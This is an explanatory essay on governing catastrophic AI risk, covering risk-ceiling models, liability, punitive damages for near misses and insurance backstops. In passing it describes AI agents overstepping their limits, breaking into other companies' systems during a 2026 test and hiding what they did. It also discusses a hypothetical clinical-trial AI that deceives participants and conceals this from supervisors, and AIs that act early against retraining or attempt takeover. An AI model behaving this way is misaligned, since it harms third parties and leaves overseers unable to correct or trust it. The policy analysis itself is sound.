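Waiting is dangerous if existing technology could cause a catastrophe at any time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk, which builds up while the world stays in a dangerous condition, from step risk, which comes with a particular change. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives asteroid strikes as an example of state risk and the creation of the first superintelligence as an example of step risk. Delaying superintelligence postpones the step risk but leaves people exposed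 for longer to asteroids and to other dangerous technologies.

AI development itself involves both kinds. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds them into a model with three main quantities. Capability, F, rises from 0, when AI fully automates coding, to 1, when it outperforms top experts. Safety knowledge, S, accumulates through research. Together they determine the monthly hazard:

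hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S).

The first term, h(F), is the danger of using a model of that ability for a month. The second is the danger of training a stronger one, which depends on how far capability advances in the month. Each increase of 0.69 in safety knowledge, S, halves both.

Suppose that crossing a range of ability takes six months, with a state hazard of 1% a month and a total step hazard of 6%. The cumulative hazard is 12%. At half the speed it is 18%, because the state hazard lasts for 12 months and the step hazard stays the same. Slowing down lowers the cumulative hazard only if the extra time produces enough safety knowledge. For example, halving both hazards would bring the total to 9%. In Gan's main scenario, the compute floors stretch development from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, the floors raise the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 80%.

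Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner make a broader version of this argument in *Existential Risk and Growth*. As Gan summarises it, faster technological development can lower total risk when stagnation is also risky. Suppose humanity faces a 0.2% risk every year until it develops technology that ends the danger, and developing that technology carries a one-time risk of 5%. The total risk is 22% if this takes 100 years and 14% if it takes 50.

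The example works because the danger ends once the technology arrives and rushing doesn't raise the one-time risk above 5%. If rushing raised that risk to 20%, the total risk on the faster path would be 28%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also treat technology as moving along a single line, which leaves out the option of moving compute from capability research to safety research.

Waiting also becomes more dangerous as development proceeds. In Gan's scenario, a month spent with the first model carries only about a 0.2% chance of catastrophe. A month with the last model would carry a 45% chance, even after the safety work that companies do while developing at full speed. An early pause is therefore fairly safe, but a late one can be worse than finishing development.

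### Two promises and one unknown

A government that adopts a ceiling must also limit how long it delays development, or a rival may overtake it. Gan asks when a government can promise to do both. If development would take 18 months at full speed and a rival would need another year to catch up, development can last at most 30 months.

His ceiling is a total hazard of 4.92% a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. He chose it so that a simple way of complying uses exactly the permitted year of delay. Without any safety knowledge, the last model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which corresponds to a 94% chance of catastrophe within one month. This hazard is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times. In the scenario, each halving takes 2.9 months if every chip is used for safety research, so reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 of the 30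 months.

These results depend on how productive safety research is. If it were half as productive as Gan assumes, the same task would take 34.4 months, and no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline. Meeting both requires at least 57% of the assumed productivity (17.2 months divided by 30). A government that can't rule out a lower figure has to give up either the ceiling or the deadline. A stricter ceiling requires more productive research. With a ceiling of exactly 1% per company, the minimum time rises to about 19 months and the minimum productivity to 64% of Gan's assumption.

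A policy that passes this test must also leave companies enough compute to develop the models. Gan constructs a policy that meets both requirements. For the first 12 months, companies use all their compute for safety research. By then they have four times as much compute, so they can repeat the original development schedule exactly a year late, using an eighth of their compute instead of half. They use the remaining seven eighths to continue the safety research.

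This policy meets both commitments if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. Over five years, customers lose 13% of the value of the AI services they would otherwise have had. Until month 30 they lose all of it, because no compute is used to serve them.

| Productivity the government can count on, compared with the assumed level | Can it promise both? | Loss of services over five years |
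| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 57% | No | – |
| 57% to 69% | Unknown | – |
| 69% | Yes | 13% |
| 100% | Yes | 4.1% |

In the last row, companies spend only 7.5 months on safety research before resuming development, and they serve some customers after that. Better evidence about productivity would therefore let a government make the same promise at less than a third of the cost, even if the research itself didn't improve.

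These figures rest on one forecasting group's judgments, not on measurements. Gan derives the productivity of safety research from the group's guess of a 40% risk under a ceiling. He treats the ceiling as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start. For such a pause to cut the risk from 75% to 40%, a month of research at the usual level must remove 8.3% of all later danger. If the 40% guess is too low, the model overstates how much research reduces the danger. Gan also assumes that companies obey, that compute grows as fast under regulation as without it, and that the danger ends with the last AI model.

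A lower starting risk does not make the promises easier to keep if the government lowers the ceiling in proportion. The limits of 57% and 69% stay the same when Gan does this for starting risks of 25%, 10% and 5%. Slower development does change how much customers lose. If development would take 36 months at full speed, they lose 43% of five years' services under the policy that begins with a year of safety research.

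### The same ceiling with very different results

Companies can obey the monthly ceiling and still create a high total risk. If their combined hazard stayed at 4.92% for all 30 months, they would have a 77% chance of causing a catastrophe, slightly more than if they had raced. A cap on the total risk for the whole period would prevent this. Keeping the total chance to 10%, for example, would limit their combined hazard to an average of about 0.35% a month.

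The result depends mainly on when companies do their safety research. A company could develop at full speed until it reached the ceiling, then slow down just enough to stay there and move the spare research compute to safety. In Gan's scenario, companies that did this would reach the ceiling after 13 months and finish with a 64.5% chance of catastrophe. The policy in the last row of the table above keeps risk within the same ceiling and results in an 8% chance.

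Gan compares this way of obeying a ceiling with versions of the AI Futures Project's other options. He adjusts each rule so that it delays no model by more than a year. The chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75% in every column:

| Rule | Main scenario | Research a quarter as productive | Research three times as productive by the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute floors | 16% | 60% | 12% |
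| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | 20% | 54% | 20% |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | 63% | 69% | 62% |
| Risk ceiling | 64.5% | 99.5% | 10% |
| Lag on research models | 68% | 87% | 56% |

The ceiling and the lag do worst when research is weak because they slow development in its late stages. Companies then spend extra months with the most dangerous models and learn little. The second column also uses a looser ceiling, because keeping it at 4.92% would delay development too long. The delay would be 52 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 95%.

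The AI Futures Project prefers to slow down late, arguing that a month is more valuable once AI systems can help with safety research. The last column shows that this can be right, since a ceiling does better than any other rule in the table if researchers become three times as productive as models improve. The disagreement is about how much people can learn about powerful models by studying weaker ones. When Gan assumes both that later research is three times as productive and that half of early knowledge becomes useless by the end, the best time for a year's pause moves from the start to month 9. Even then, waiting only reduces the chance of catastrophe to 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

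Companies may put off safety research even if they would benefit from doing it early. The AI Futures Project concedes that monthly assessments reward low risk in the near term and may not encourage long-term research. Adding a compute floor for safety would address this, because companies would have to start the research long before they reached the ceiling.

### Limits that move with the evidence

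A ceiling also has to account for new information. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adjustable cap on how far a developer can scale up a technology in each period. In their model, scaling can't be undone, the developer may know more than the regulator, and the developer gains more from success or loses less from failure than society does.

The regulator works out the path it would choose itself, given what it knows, and makes that path the maximum. The maximum rises quickly if the evidence is reassuring and stays where it is if the evidence is alarming.

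A developer that goes as fast as the rules allow does exactly what the regulator would have done, while one that goes more slowly has probably seen bad news or expects to learn something worth waiting for. Because the developer favours the technology more than society does, any good reason for it to hold back is also a good reason for society, so its private knowledge can only improve the outcome. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives a better result in the worst case, whatever the developer knows and however strongly it favours the technology.

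They also prove that the moving limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the government would never want to replace later. For example, if the government had promised a subsidy to developers that reached the limit, it would do better to cancel the subsidy once development was under way, because the subsidy could then only discourage a developer with bad news from stopping. A developer that foresaw this would not trust the promise.

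The results still hold if slower scaling gives researchers time to remove the danger. However, the guarantee covers only uncertainty about the developer, so the regulator still needs a sound estimate of the danger to choose the path, as it does for the staged trials of Guerreiro and colleagues. The AI Futures Project would instead tighten its ceiling if China also regulated and relax it if China sped up.

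### Measuring a risk of 1% a month

The main objection to the ceiling is that nobody can measure the risk that precisely. The AI Futures Project notes that an existing outside assessment by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives no numerical estimate of risk. A year without a catastrophe can't show which of two estimates was right either, because such a year is likely even when the estimates differ by a factor of ten. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month, there is a 70% chance that a year passes without a catastrophe, and if each runs 0.1%, the chance is 96%.

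Averaging the assessors' estimates doesn't solve this. If three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.5% and 6%, the average is 2.2% and the company breaks the rule. Without the third assessor, the average is 0.3% and the company passes. The choice of assessors can therefore matter more than what the company does, and both companies and governments have reasons to influence that choice. The AI Futures Project warns that companies will press assessors for low estimates and that a government could use high ones to punish a company it dislikes. A breach of a compute floor is much easier to prove than a breach of a risk ceiling.

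The assessors need not be exact for the ceiling to help, but a rough calculation from Gan's formulas suggests that a twofold underestimate of the risk would weaken it considerably and a tenfold one would make it nearly useless. At full speed, the companies reach his ceiling after 13 months, with an 18% chance that a catastrophe has already happened. If assessors saw only half of the true risk, they would intervene after 15 months, when that chance was 28%. If they saw a tenth of it, they would intervene after 17 months, when the chance was 57% and the last model was less than a month away. Current estimates of the risk differ by more than a factor of ten. A 75% chance of catastrophe implies 27 times as much cumulative hazard as a 5% chance, which is at the low end of the survey medians that Gan cites, although those estimates don't all cover the same event or period.

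More specific forecasts might narrow the gap. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes that an outside or government agency build forecasting systems from frontier models and give them read-only access to every developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each system would independently estimate the chance of particular events, such as a biological disaster following a model's release, over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. High estimates would trigger regulation even if no one had yet observed the dangerous ability. If the systems also forecast smaller incidents, the agency could check those forecasts against what happened, though a good record on them would not prove that a system can predict extinction.

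A clearer definition of failure would also help. The AI Futures Project suggests an early threshold, such as when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centres. Assessors could investigate this threshold more directly than the chance of extinction, and a government might still be able to act when it was crossed.

The other rules have the same problem. A government that requires at least 25% of compute to go to safety research has also judged how dangerous AI is and how well the research works, without writing down a probability. But compute floors are less sensitive to mistakes in that judgment. Gan tested ten versions of how safety research might work, and floors reduced the chance of catastrophe in all of them, by 15 to 71 percentage points. The ceiling's effect ranged from reducing the chance by 74 points to increasing it by 24. A government could therefore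 start with compute floors, which auditors can check, and use the assessors' estimates only to make the rules stricter. A mistakenly low estimate would then leave the floors in place.

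## Liability for developers and damages for near misses

Assessors who enforce a risk ceiling have to judge an AI system's danger before it causes harm, while a court judges it afterwards, when it can see what the system did and whom it hurt. Liability therefore works like a tax that a company pays only after causing harm. A developer that expects to pay for all the damage it does has the same reason to be careful as one that pays a Pigouvian tax in advance.

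Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability suits AI better than it suits climate change, where a tax works well. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, so a government can tax emissions by the tonne, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular car. He expects a tax on AI to be harder to set, because two models of the same size may differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and liability to be easier to assign, because a victim can often identify the model that caused the harm and its developer.

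### Negligence and strict liability

Tort law lets people sue over harm that doesn't come from a broken contract. Its ordinary rule, negligence, requires a company to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable injuries, and a victim must show that the company failed to do so. Under strict liability, the company pays for harm it causes, however careful it was. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) explains that American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are unusual and very risky even when people take reasonable care. Blasting with dynamite is a standard example.

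An example with invented numbers shows why the choice matters. A developer would earn $25 million from a model that has a 1% chance of doing $5 billion of harm, which it could afford to pay. Standard tests cost $10 million and cut the chance to 0.4%. A new safety method would cost another $5 million and cut it to 0.1%. If a court counts the standard tests as reasonable care, the average results are:

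| Developer's choice | Society's gain | Developer's gain under negligence | Developer's gain under strict liability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tests | –$25 million | –$25 million | –$25 million |
| Standard tests | –$5 million | $15 million | –$5 million |
| Standard tests and new method | $5 million | $10 million | $5 million |

A developer liable only for negligence runs the standard tests and releases a model that leaves society worse off. Strict liability would also make it pay for the accidents those tests miss, so it develops the new method.

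Negligence law also doesn't cover the decision to build the model at all. In Filan's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil points out that after a car hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a smaller car would have done. A victim of AI would likewise have to name a precaution that would have prevented the injury, which is difficult when nobody knows how to make such systems safe. American product liability is nominally strict, but a victim alleging a design defect must usually show that a reasonable alternative design existed, so Weil expects it to work much like negligence.

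Victims may also lack evidence of negligence. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, argues that they can't prove it when the relevant choices about design and training are hidden inside a few companies. It adds that developers use contracts to pass liability to smaller firms, which can do little to test or safeguard the models.

The case against strict liability is that a developer would pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit. If a model brought its developer $20 billion and its customers another $15 billion, with an expected harm of $25 billion, society would gain from its release but the developer would lose. In an article for Lawfare, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue for giving tort law a supporting role until regulators take over, and worry that strict liability might hold back innovation. Weil replies that governments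 can subsidise the useful kinds of AI directly instead of excusing every developer from paying for part of the harm it causes. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could raise the cost of insuring against injury so much that it hurts the people it should protect.

### A debt larger than the company

Strict liability works as intended only if the company can pay for the harm it causes. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment-proof problem" in 1986. A company worth $500 billion can lose at most $500 billion, so if its AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, its expected liability is at most $5 billion. At $10 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people would cost $80,000 trillion, so the expected harm is $800 trillion, or 160,000 times the company's maximum expected liability.

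Even the $5 billion is too high, because no court could collect it after extinction. Liability therefore gives the owners no reason to take care beyond those they already have.

The problem arises even in disasters far short of extinction. A disaster that costs $50 trillion and one that costs $1 trillion would both bankrupt the company, so it gains nothing from a safeguard that would turn the first into the second. Weil makes the same point for general readers in *Your AI Breaks It?*.

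One remedy, proposed by Friedman (2025), is to make frontier AI companies jointly liable for any catastrophic damages that one of them can't pay. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), the proposal is modeled on American state guaranty associations, through which insurers pay the claims of a failed competitor. Five companies worth $500 billion each could together pay for a $2 trillion disaster, and each would have a reason to watch the others. But the damages for extinction would still be 32,000 times their combined $2.5 trillion, down from 160,000 times the worth of a single company. Responding to a similar suggestion under his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil said that joint liability raises the largest payable harm by less than a factor of ten.

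### Charging for a disaster that did not happen

Weil would instead make companies pay before a catastrophe happens, when they cause smaller harms that show they were risking one. He would apply strict liability to training and deploying AI systems with unpredictable abilities and goals, and let victims collect punitive damages on top of compensation for their own harm. Courts normally award punitive damages to punish outrageous conduct, but Weil would use them to charge companies for the catastrophe they had risked.

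Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it can't recruit enough participants honestly, it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human supervisors. Weil supposes that 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so they receive $10 million in total compensation. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected loss is therefore $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million.

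For more complicated cases, his post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula:

S = N × (Cₚ/Cₜ) × (Eₚ/Eₐ).

S is the punitive damages for one victim. N is the harm that no court could ever collect damages for, as expected when the company trained or deployed the system. Cₚ is the victim's compensation, and Cₜ is the total harm the company should have expected to compensate. Eₚ measures how much precautions that protect this victim reduce the risk of catastrophe. Eₚ is 1 if halving the victim's expected harm halves that risk, and 0.2 if halving the harm reduces the risk by only 10%. Eₐ is the average of Eₚ across all victims.

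Suppose the same AI system also made ordinary dosing errors that cost another 100 patients $100,000 each. Preventing deception would do much to prevent a catastrophe (Eₚ = 1), but preventing dosing errors would do little (Eₚ = 0.2), so the average Eₚ is 0.6. Each deceived participant then receives $16.7 million in punitive damages and each of the other patients receives $3.3 million, and the total is still $2 billion.

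In both examples the company is certain to face the lawsuits. If the system had only a 10% chance of revealing its faults in this way, an award of $2 billion would cost the company $200 million on average, a tenth of the risk it created. To make the average cost equal the risk, the court would have to award $20 billion. The formula gives $20 billion if Cₜ is the harm expected in advance, which is a tenth of the harm that occurred. But Weil suggests that courts could estimate Cₜ by adding up the harm the system actually did, which would reduce the award to $2 billion.

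Awards this large can make a company judgment-proof again. The table shows what a court would have to award for different chances that a near miss reaches it before any catastrophe, and how large an extinction risk a company worth $500 billion could pay for in full:

| Chance of a near miss in court | Award for a one-in-a-million risk of extinction | Largest risk the company could pay for |
| --- | --- | --- |
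| 100% | $80 billion | 1 in 160,000 |
| 50% | $160 billion | 1 in 320,000 |
| 10% | $800 billion | 1 in 1.6 million |
| 1% | $8 trillion | 1 in 16 million |

The AI Futures Project's ceiling would let each company run a 1% risk every month, which is 1,600 times the highest risk in the table. For dangers of that size, the rule would bankrupt any company whose AI caused a near miss. Weil acknowledges that an award would be too big to pay if a system had, say, a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. The threat of bankruptcy would still deter companies, since one worth $500 billion with a 10% chance of a near miss would expect to lose $50 billion. But that company would gain nothing from cutting a 1% extinction risk to 0.1% unless the same work also made the near miss less likely.

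### Accidents that never give a warning

The proposal depends on small accidents coming before large ones. Weil says it requires only a high probability that a dangerous system will cause at least one small accident before it causes a catastrophe. In principle it could work without any accident happening, because a company that expects to pay for near misses will try to prevent them.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil, worried that the most capable systems might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil gave several reasons to expect failures between these extremes. An AI with a narrow goal, such as finishing a clinical trial, may not care if people catch it afterwards. Another might try to take over and fail. An AI that expects its developer to change its goals through retraining may act early, even if it is unlikely to succeed. Even if one system gives no warning,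 a slightly different one might.

These reasons are weaker for a system that can judge its own chances of success and wait. Greater ability would then make a catastrophe more likely and a failed attempt less likely, so the court would need to make its largest awards in the cases it is least likely to see. Weil doesn't think there are strong reasons to expect this, but he concedes that developers and insurers who are confident of avoiding near misses may take far too much risk, and that governments would then need other tools.

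Liability could also encourage companies to prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings without reducing the larger risk. A developer might train its model never to deceive people in clinical trials without making it any more trustworthy elsewhere. Weil answers that damages depend heavily on whether preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk, and that under his formula, making near misses rarer raises the award for each one. If the chance in the clinical trial example fell from 10% to 1%, the award would rise from $20 billion to $200 billion and the company would still expect to pay $2 billion. However, the court would have to know how unlikely the accident had been. Once the chance fell below 0.4%, the award would also exceed the company's $500 billion, so making near misses even rarer would reduce what the company expected to pay.

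Hiding a near miss is cheaper than preventing one. A company that would owe $10 million in compensation but $2 billion in punitive damages has a strong incentive to settle secretly. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil suggests paying part of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety, but this would give victims a reason to help the company hide the incident. If a victim could keep only $5 million of a $20 million award, a secret settlement of $10 million would leave both better off. A near-miss rule would therefore need a separate duty to report incidents, with penalties for concealment.

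*Product Safety in the Age of AI* (Chen and Hua, 2026) models companies that sell partly autonomous products, such as self-driving cars, which cause ordinary accidents and may also carry an extreme risk too large for full liability. In the model, making companies pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can discourage excessive autonomy and benefit society, even if it reduces research. A well-designed liability rule can also produce the right amount of research if that research lowers AI's risks in general, but not if it lowers only the extreme risk. In that case, regulation that limits the extreme risk directly may work better.

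Suppose a product causes $100 million in ordinary harm and another $400 million in expected extreme harm. A court that charges five times the ordinary harm collects the right total of $500 million. Research that reduces both kinds of harm by 10% saves society and the company $50 million each. But research that halves only the extreme harm saves society $200 million and the company nothing, while research that halves only the ordinary harm saves society $50 million and the company $250 million. Weil's formula avoids this mismatch because it charges for the extreme risk itself, so a company that reduces the risk owes less. To apply it, the court must be able to tell how large the risk was.

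### What a jury would have to estimate

Weil suggests that specialists test each way the system might cause a catastrophe. They would estimate the chance that it was able to do so and the chance that it would have tried if it could. If those chances were 1% and 0.1%, and the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the expected harm would be $100 million. Adding up the expected harm from all the tested routes gives a minimum, since there may be others that nobody thought of.

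The jury should estimate the risk as a reasonable person with the company's information would have at the time of training or release, so it would have to ignore what the accident later revealed. A system that has failed in a small way is probably misaligned, which makes it look more dangerous, but it is also about to be withdrawn, which reduces the danger. Each side would bring its own experts. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed leaving juries less discretion by using a set formula that increases the damages for each listed warning sign an accident meets. Weil finds that formula arbitrary, though he would welcome a better one in a statute.

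Weil thinks jurors don't need to be accurate as long as their errors don't lean in one direction, because companies respond to the average award they expect. This reasoning fails for awards larger than a company can pay. If the right award is $400 billion, and half of all juries award nothing while the other half award $800 billion, the average is correct. But a company worth $500 billion can't pay more than that, so it expects to lose only $250 billion.

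Weil's stronger reply is that every policy on AI risk needs some estimate of the danger, and that a jury makes its estimate later than a regulator, after seeing how the system failed. But a jury must also turn its estimate into a sum of money, so an estimate ten times too high produces an award ten times too high. Compute floors are less sensitive to such errors. Liability also fails to deter a developer that sees no danger, which Weil would address by requiring insurance.

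The legal barriers are more immediate. Weil thinks courts could treat advanced AI as abnormally dangerous without departing far from existing law, although he doesn't expect this soon. Punitive damages would require a much larger change. American law generally allows them only for malice or recklessness, and there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. The Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. In Weil's clinical trial example, participants receive 200 times their compensation. At nine times, they would receive $90 million in total, less than 5% of the $2 billion that the company should pay.

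Weil replies that punitive damages are meant to deter conduct that compensation alone would deter too little, and that this purpose doesn't depend on malice. Two leading law and economics scholars, Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell, made a similar argument decades ago, but courts haven't followed it. Weil therefore puts more hope in legislation. A state could drop the malice requirement by statute. A clear statute would warn companies in advance, which might satisfy the Supreme Court's concern about fairness. It would also take effect before the first lawsuit, whereas AI might advance too quickly for courts to develop the rule case by case.

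Even a perfect liability statute would not cover every harm. If one company publishes a model that helps foreign competitors catch up, and a third company then neglects safety to stay ahead and causes a disaster, no court would hold the first company responsible. Foreign developers may also ignore American judgments, and liability is much less effective if a government takes over the leading AI companies.

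### The break-ins of 2026

Several accidents in the summer of 2026 resembled the near misses Weil had described. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. Hundreds of agents took part and tried to hide what they had done, according to Playtech.ro's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (Scarcella and Merken, 2026) recounts that Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three companies, and that Meta reported that one of its models had breached another company.

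The known damage was small. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) calls the data loss at Hugging Face fairly benign, since the agents took the answers to a test. Porcaro adds that OpenAI needed almost a week to realise it was responsible, and that it later disclosed breaches of several other public services. An ordinary damages claim would cover the cost of investigating and repairing the systems.

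Under a near-miss rule, a jury would have had to put a dollar value on the harm that could have happened instead. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing resources. At $10 million a life, that equals the expected loss from a one-in-800-million chance of extinction. If the chance had been one in a million, the punitive damages would be at least $80 billion, and at one in 10,000 they would be $8 trillion. A jury could not tell from the damage at Hugging Face which of these figures was right.

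The jury would have some evidence about the agents, which went beyond the limits people had set for them, attacked another company and tried to cover their tracks. Controls that prevented this would probably also make it harder for a more capable model to escape. OpenAI could answer that the agents were only trying to cheat on a test, so they were never likely to do anything worse. Under Weil's approach, this would help OpenAI only if it could show that it had good reason to believe so before the test began. That would be difficult, because OpenAI took almost a week to recognise its own agents' work.

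Product liability would be of little use here, because the agents were running in an internal test and OpenAI hadn't sold them to anyone. This is one reason Weil wants strict liability to cover training as well as deployment.

Hugging Face didn't sue. Delangue said his company lacked the time and money for a legal fight. Reports up to the end of September 2026 mention no settlement, and no lawsuit by the three companies that Anthropic's models breached. On 29 September, a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, brought the first lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

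The group wasn't a victim of the break-in, but it argues that California's unfair competition law allows it to sue over a violation of the state's computer access law, according to Playtech.ro. It wants a court to order OpenAI to keep its technology out of other people's systems. OpenAI agrees that the incident was serious but says the lawsuit has no merit. If the group wins, the order may make OpenAI more careful, but it will not put a price on the risk.

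The incident supports Weil's claim that current law deters too little. Hugging Face, with a modest loss and a much larger opponent, decided that suing wasn't worthwhile, so no court will assess its damages. The prospect of punitive damages in the billions would probably have changed that decision. If the break-in had not already become public, that prospect would also have given OpenAI a strong reason to offer Hugging Face the computing resources in return for silence.

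### The law at the end of 2026

Because Congress has moved slowly on AI legislation, lawsuits under existing law are one of the main near-term routes to compensation for Americans harmed by AI, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). The law firm Clyde & Co expects responsibility to stay with the organisations that develop, deploy or control an AI system, even when the system acts on its own (*When AI Becomes the Threat Actor*, 2026).

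California's Assembly Bill 316 prevents a company from defending itself by claiming that the AI acted autonomously. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case, including negligence where the law requires it.

SB 813, another California bill, as introduced in 2025, would have given developers a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage if an approved private safety body had certified their model. This would have rewarded companies for passing the certifier's tests but given them little reason to go further, much as a negligence rule does. Developers could also have escaped liability for an accident that the certifier had failed to foresee.

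The Future of Life Institute wants states to do the opposite. Its model bill of July 2026 would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims wouldn't have to prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. This would help victims of a disaster that the developer could afford to pay for. But a break-in as harmless as the one at Hugging Face would probably not count as catastrophic, so the bill would not cover most of the near misses that Weil's proposal depends on.

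Some lawyers would rather adapt product liability. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, would ask whether a safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers expected. Under this test, companies wouldn't owe damages every time a safeguard failed, so the law wouldn't penalise them for adding one. The test is easier to apply to a customer who has read a warning than to an outsider who never chose to use the product, and most victims of a catastrophe would be outsiders.

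The European Union relies more on rules that apply before release, as Guerreiro and colleagues note, but it is also extending strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers AI systems placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and makes it easier for victims to prove their case, according to Agent Liability EU's *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake*. Victims must still prove that the product was defective, and only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position couldn't use it. In 2025, the European Commission abandoned a separate proposal for an AI liability directive. The revised Product Liability Directive compensates people for their losses, so a developer owes nothing under it for a catastrophe it narrowly avoided.

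## Compulsory insurance with a government backstop

Making developers liable for a catastrophe has little effect if they could never pay for one. The United States faced this problem with nuclear accidents in the 1950s, and it faced a shortage of terrorism insurance after the September 2001 attacks. In both cases Congress combined private insurance with a government backstop, and both schemes now serve as models for AI insurance.

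### Why correlated losses defeat insurance

An insurer turns many unpredictable losses into a fairly predictable total. Suppose it covers 100,000 houses, each with a 1% chance of burning down in a year at a cost of $1 million. It expects to pay $10,000 per house, or $1 billion in total. If the fires are unrelated, the standard deviation of the average claim is only about $315, so a premium of $11,000 will almost certainly cover the year's claims.

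This works much less well if the losses tend to arrive together. With n policies, each with variance σ², and a correlation of r between any two of them, the variance of the average loss is

σ²/n + (1 − 1/n) × r × σ².

As the insurer adds policies, σ²/n shrinks towards zero, but the rest of the expression approaches r × σ². That much variance remains however many customers the insurer finds. The table gives the standard deviation of the average claim in the example:

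| Number of policies | No correlation | Correlation of 0.1 | Correlation of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | $44,500 | $52,600 | $99,500 |
| 100 | $9,950 | $32,800 | $99,500 |
| 100,000 | $315 | $31,500 | $99,500 |

In this example, even a correlation of 0.1 could come from one kind of event, expected once in a thousand years, that destroys every house at once. The insurer would then owe $100 billion after collecting $1.1 billion in premiums.

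Frontier AI has few developers to insure, and their models may share weaknesses, so it belongs near the top right of the table. The economic case for a backstop against losses of this kind is that a government can borrow after a disaster and repay the debt over decades, though this works only if taxpayers survive the disaster.

### Four functions of insurance

Insurance compensates victims, puts a price on risk, gives the insurer a reason to monitor its customers, and can fund prevention. Extinction affects each of these functions differently.

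Insurance can't compensate anyone after extinction, and premiums don't reflect extinction risk because nobody would be left to file a claim. Suppose a policy covers up to $2 billion, and a model has a 0.1% chance of causing a $2 billion accident and a separate 1% chance of causing extinction. The fair premium is about $2 million, and it would stay about the same even if the developer eliminated the extinction risk.

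Insurers' monitoring can still help, but only indirectly. An insurer worried about a $2 billion cyberattack may require controls that also make it harder for a model to escape, though it has no financial reason to look for dangers that lead only to extinction. Spending on prevention keeps its full value because it takes effect before the disaster, but a private insurer will fund only research that reduces its own claims.

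### The nuclear scheme

When the US government began to license commercial nuclear power, electricity companies largely refused to build plants without affordable insurance. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price–Anderson Act. Under the Act, a reactor's owner must accept all liability for radioactive damage to the public and, after a severe release, give up most of its legal defences. Victims therefore don't need to prove negligence or work out whether the owner, the designer or a supplier was at fault.

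The money comes in layers, which the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private insurance | A pool of insurance companies | $500 million per site |
| Charges after an accident | The owners of all 95 covered reactors | Up to $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5% more, which brings the overall total to about $16.3 billion |
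| Further compensation | Whoever Congress decides | No fixed amount |

Owners owe at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full charges would take more than six years. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the average premium for the private layer at a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, or only 0.2% of the cover. The largest payout so far, after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, was about $71 million. No accident has reached the second layer, so nobody knows how well it would work.

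Suppose an accident at one reactor did $50 billion of damage to the public. The insurers would pay $0.5 billion and the reactor owners about $15.8 billion, leaving $33.7 billion for taxpayers or the victims. The company at fault would lose its plant, but like every other owner it would pay at most $166 million for each reactor it owned, or about 0.3% of the public's losses per reactor. This creates moral hazard, which the shared charge partly offsets by giving the other owners a financial reason to watch for carelessness.

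Critics call the cap a subsidy, and its size depends on how often accidents exceed the cap. If a $50 billion accident happened once in 100,000 reactor-years, the uncovered damage would average about $340,000 per reactor a year, less than a third of the typical premium. If it happened once in 10,000 reactor-years, the average would be $3.4 million, or three times the premium. The 2011 Fukushima disaster involved three reactors and did more than $90 billion of damage. The liability limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion.

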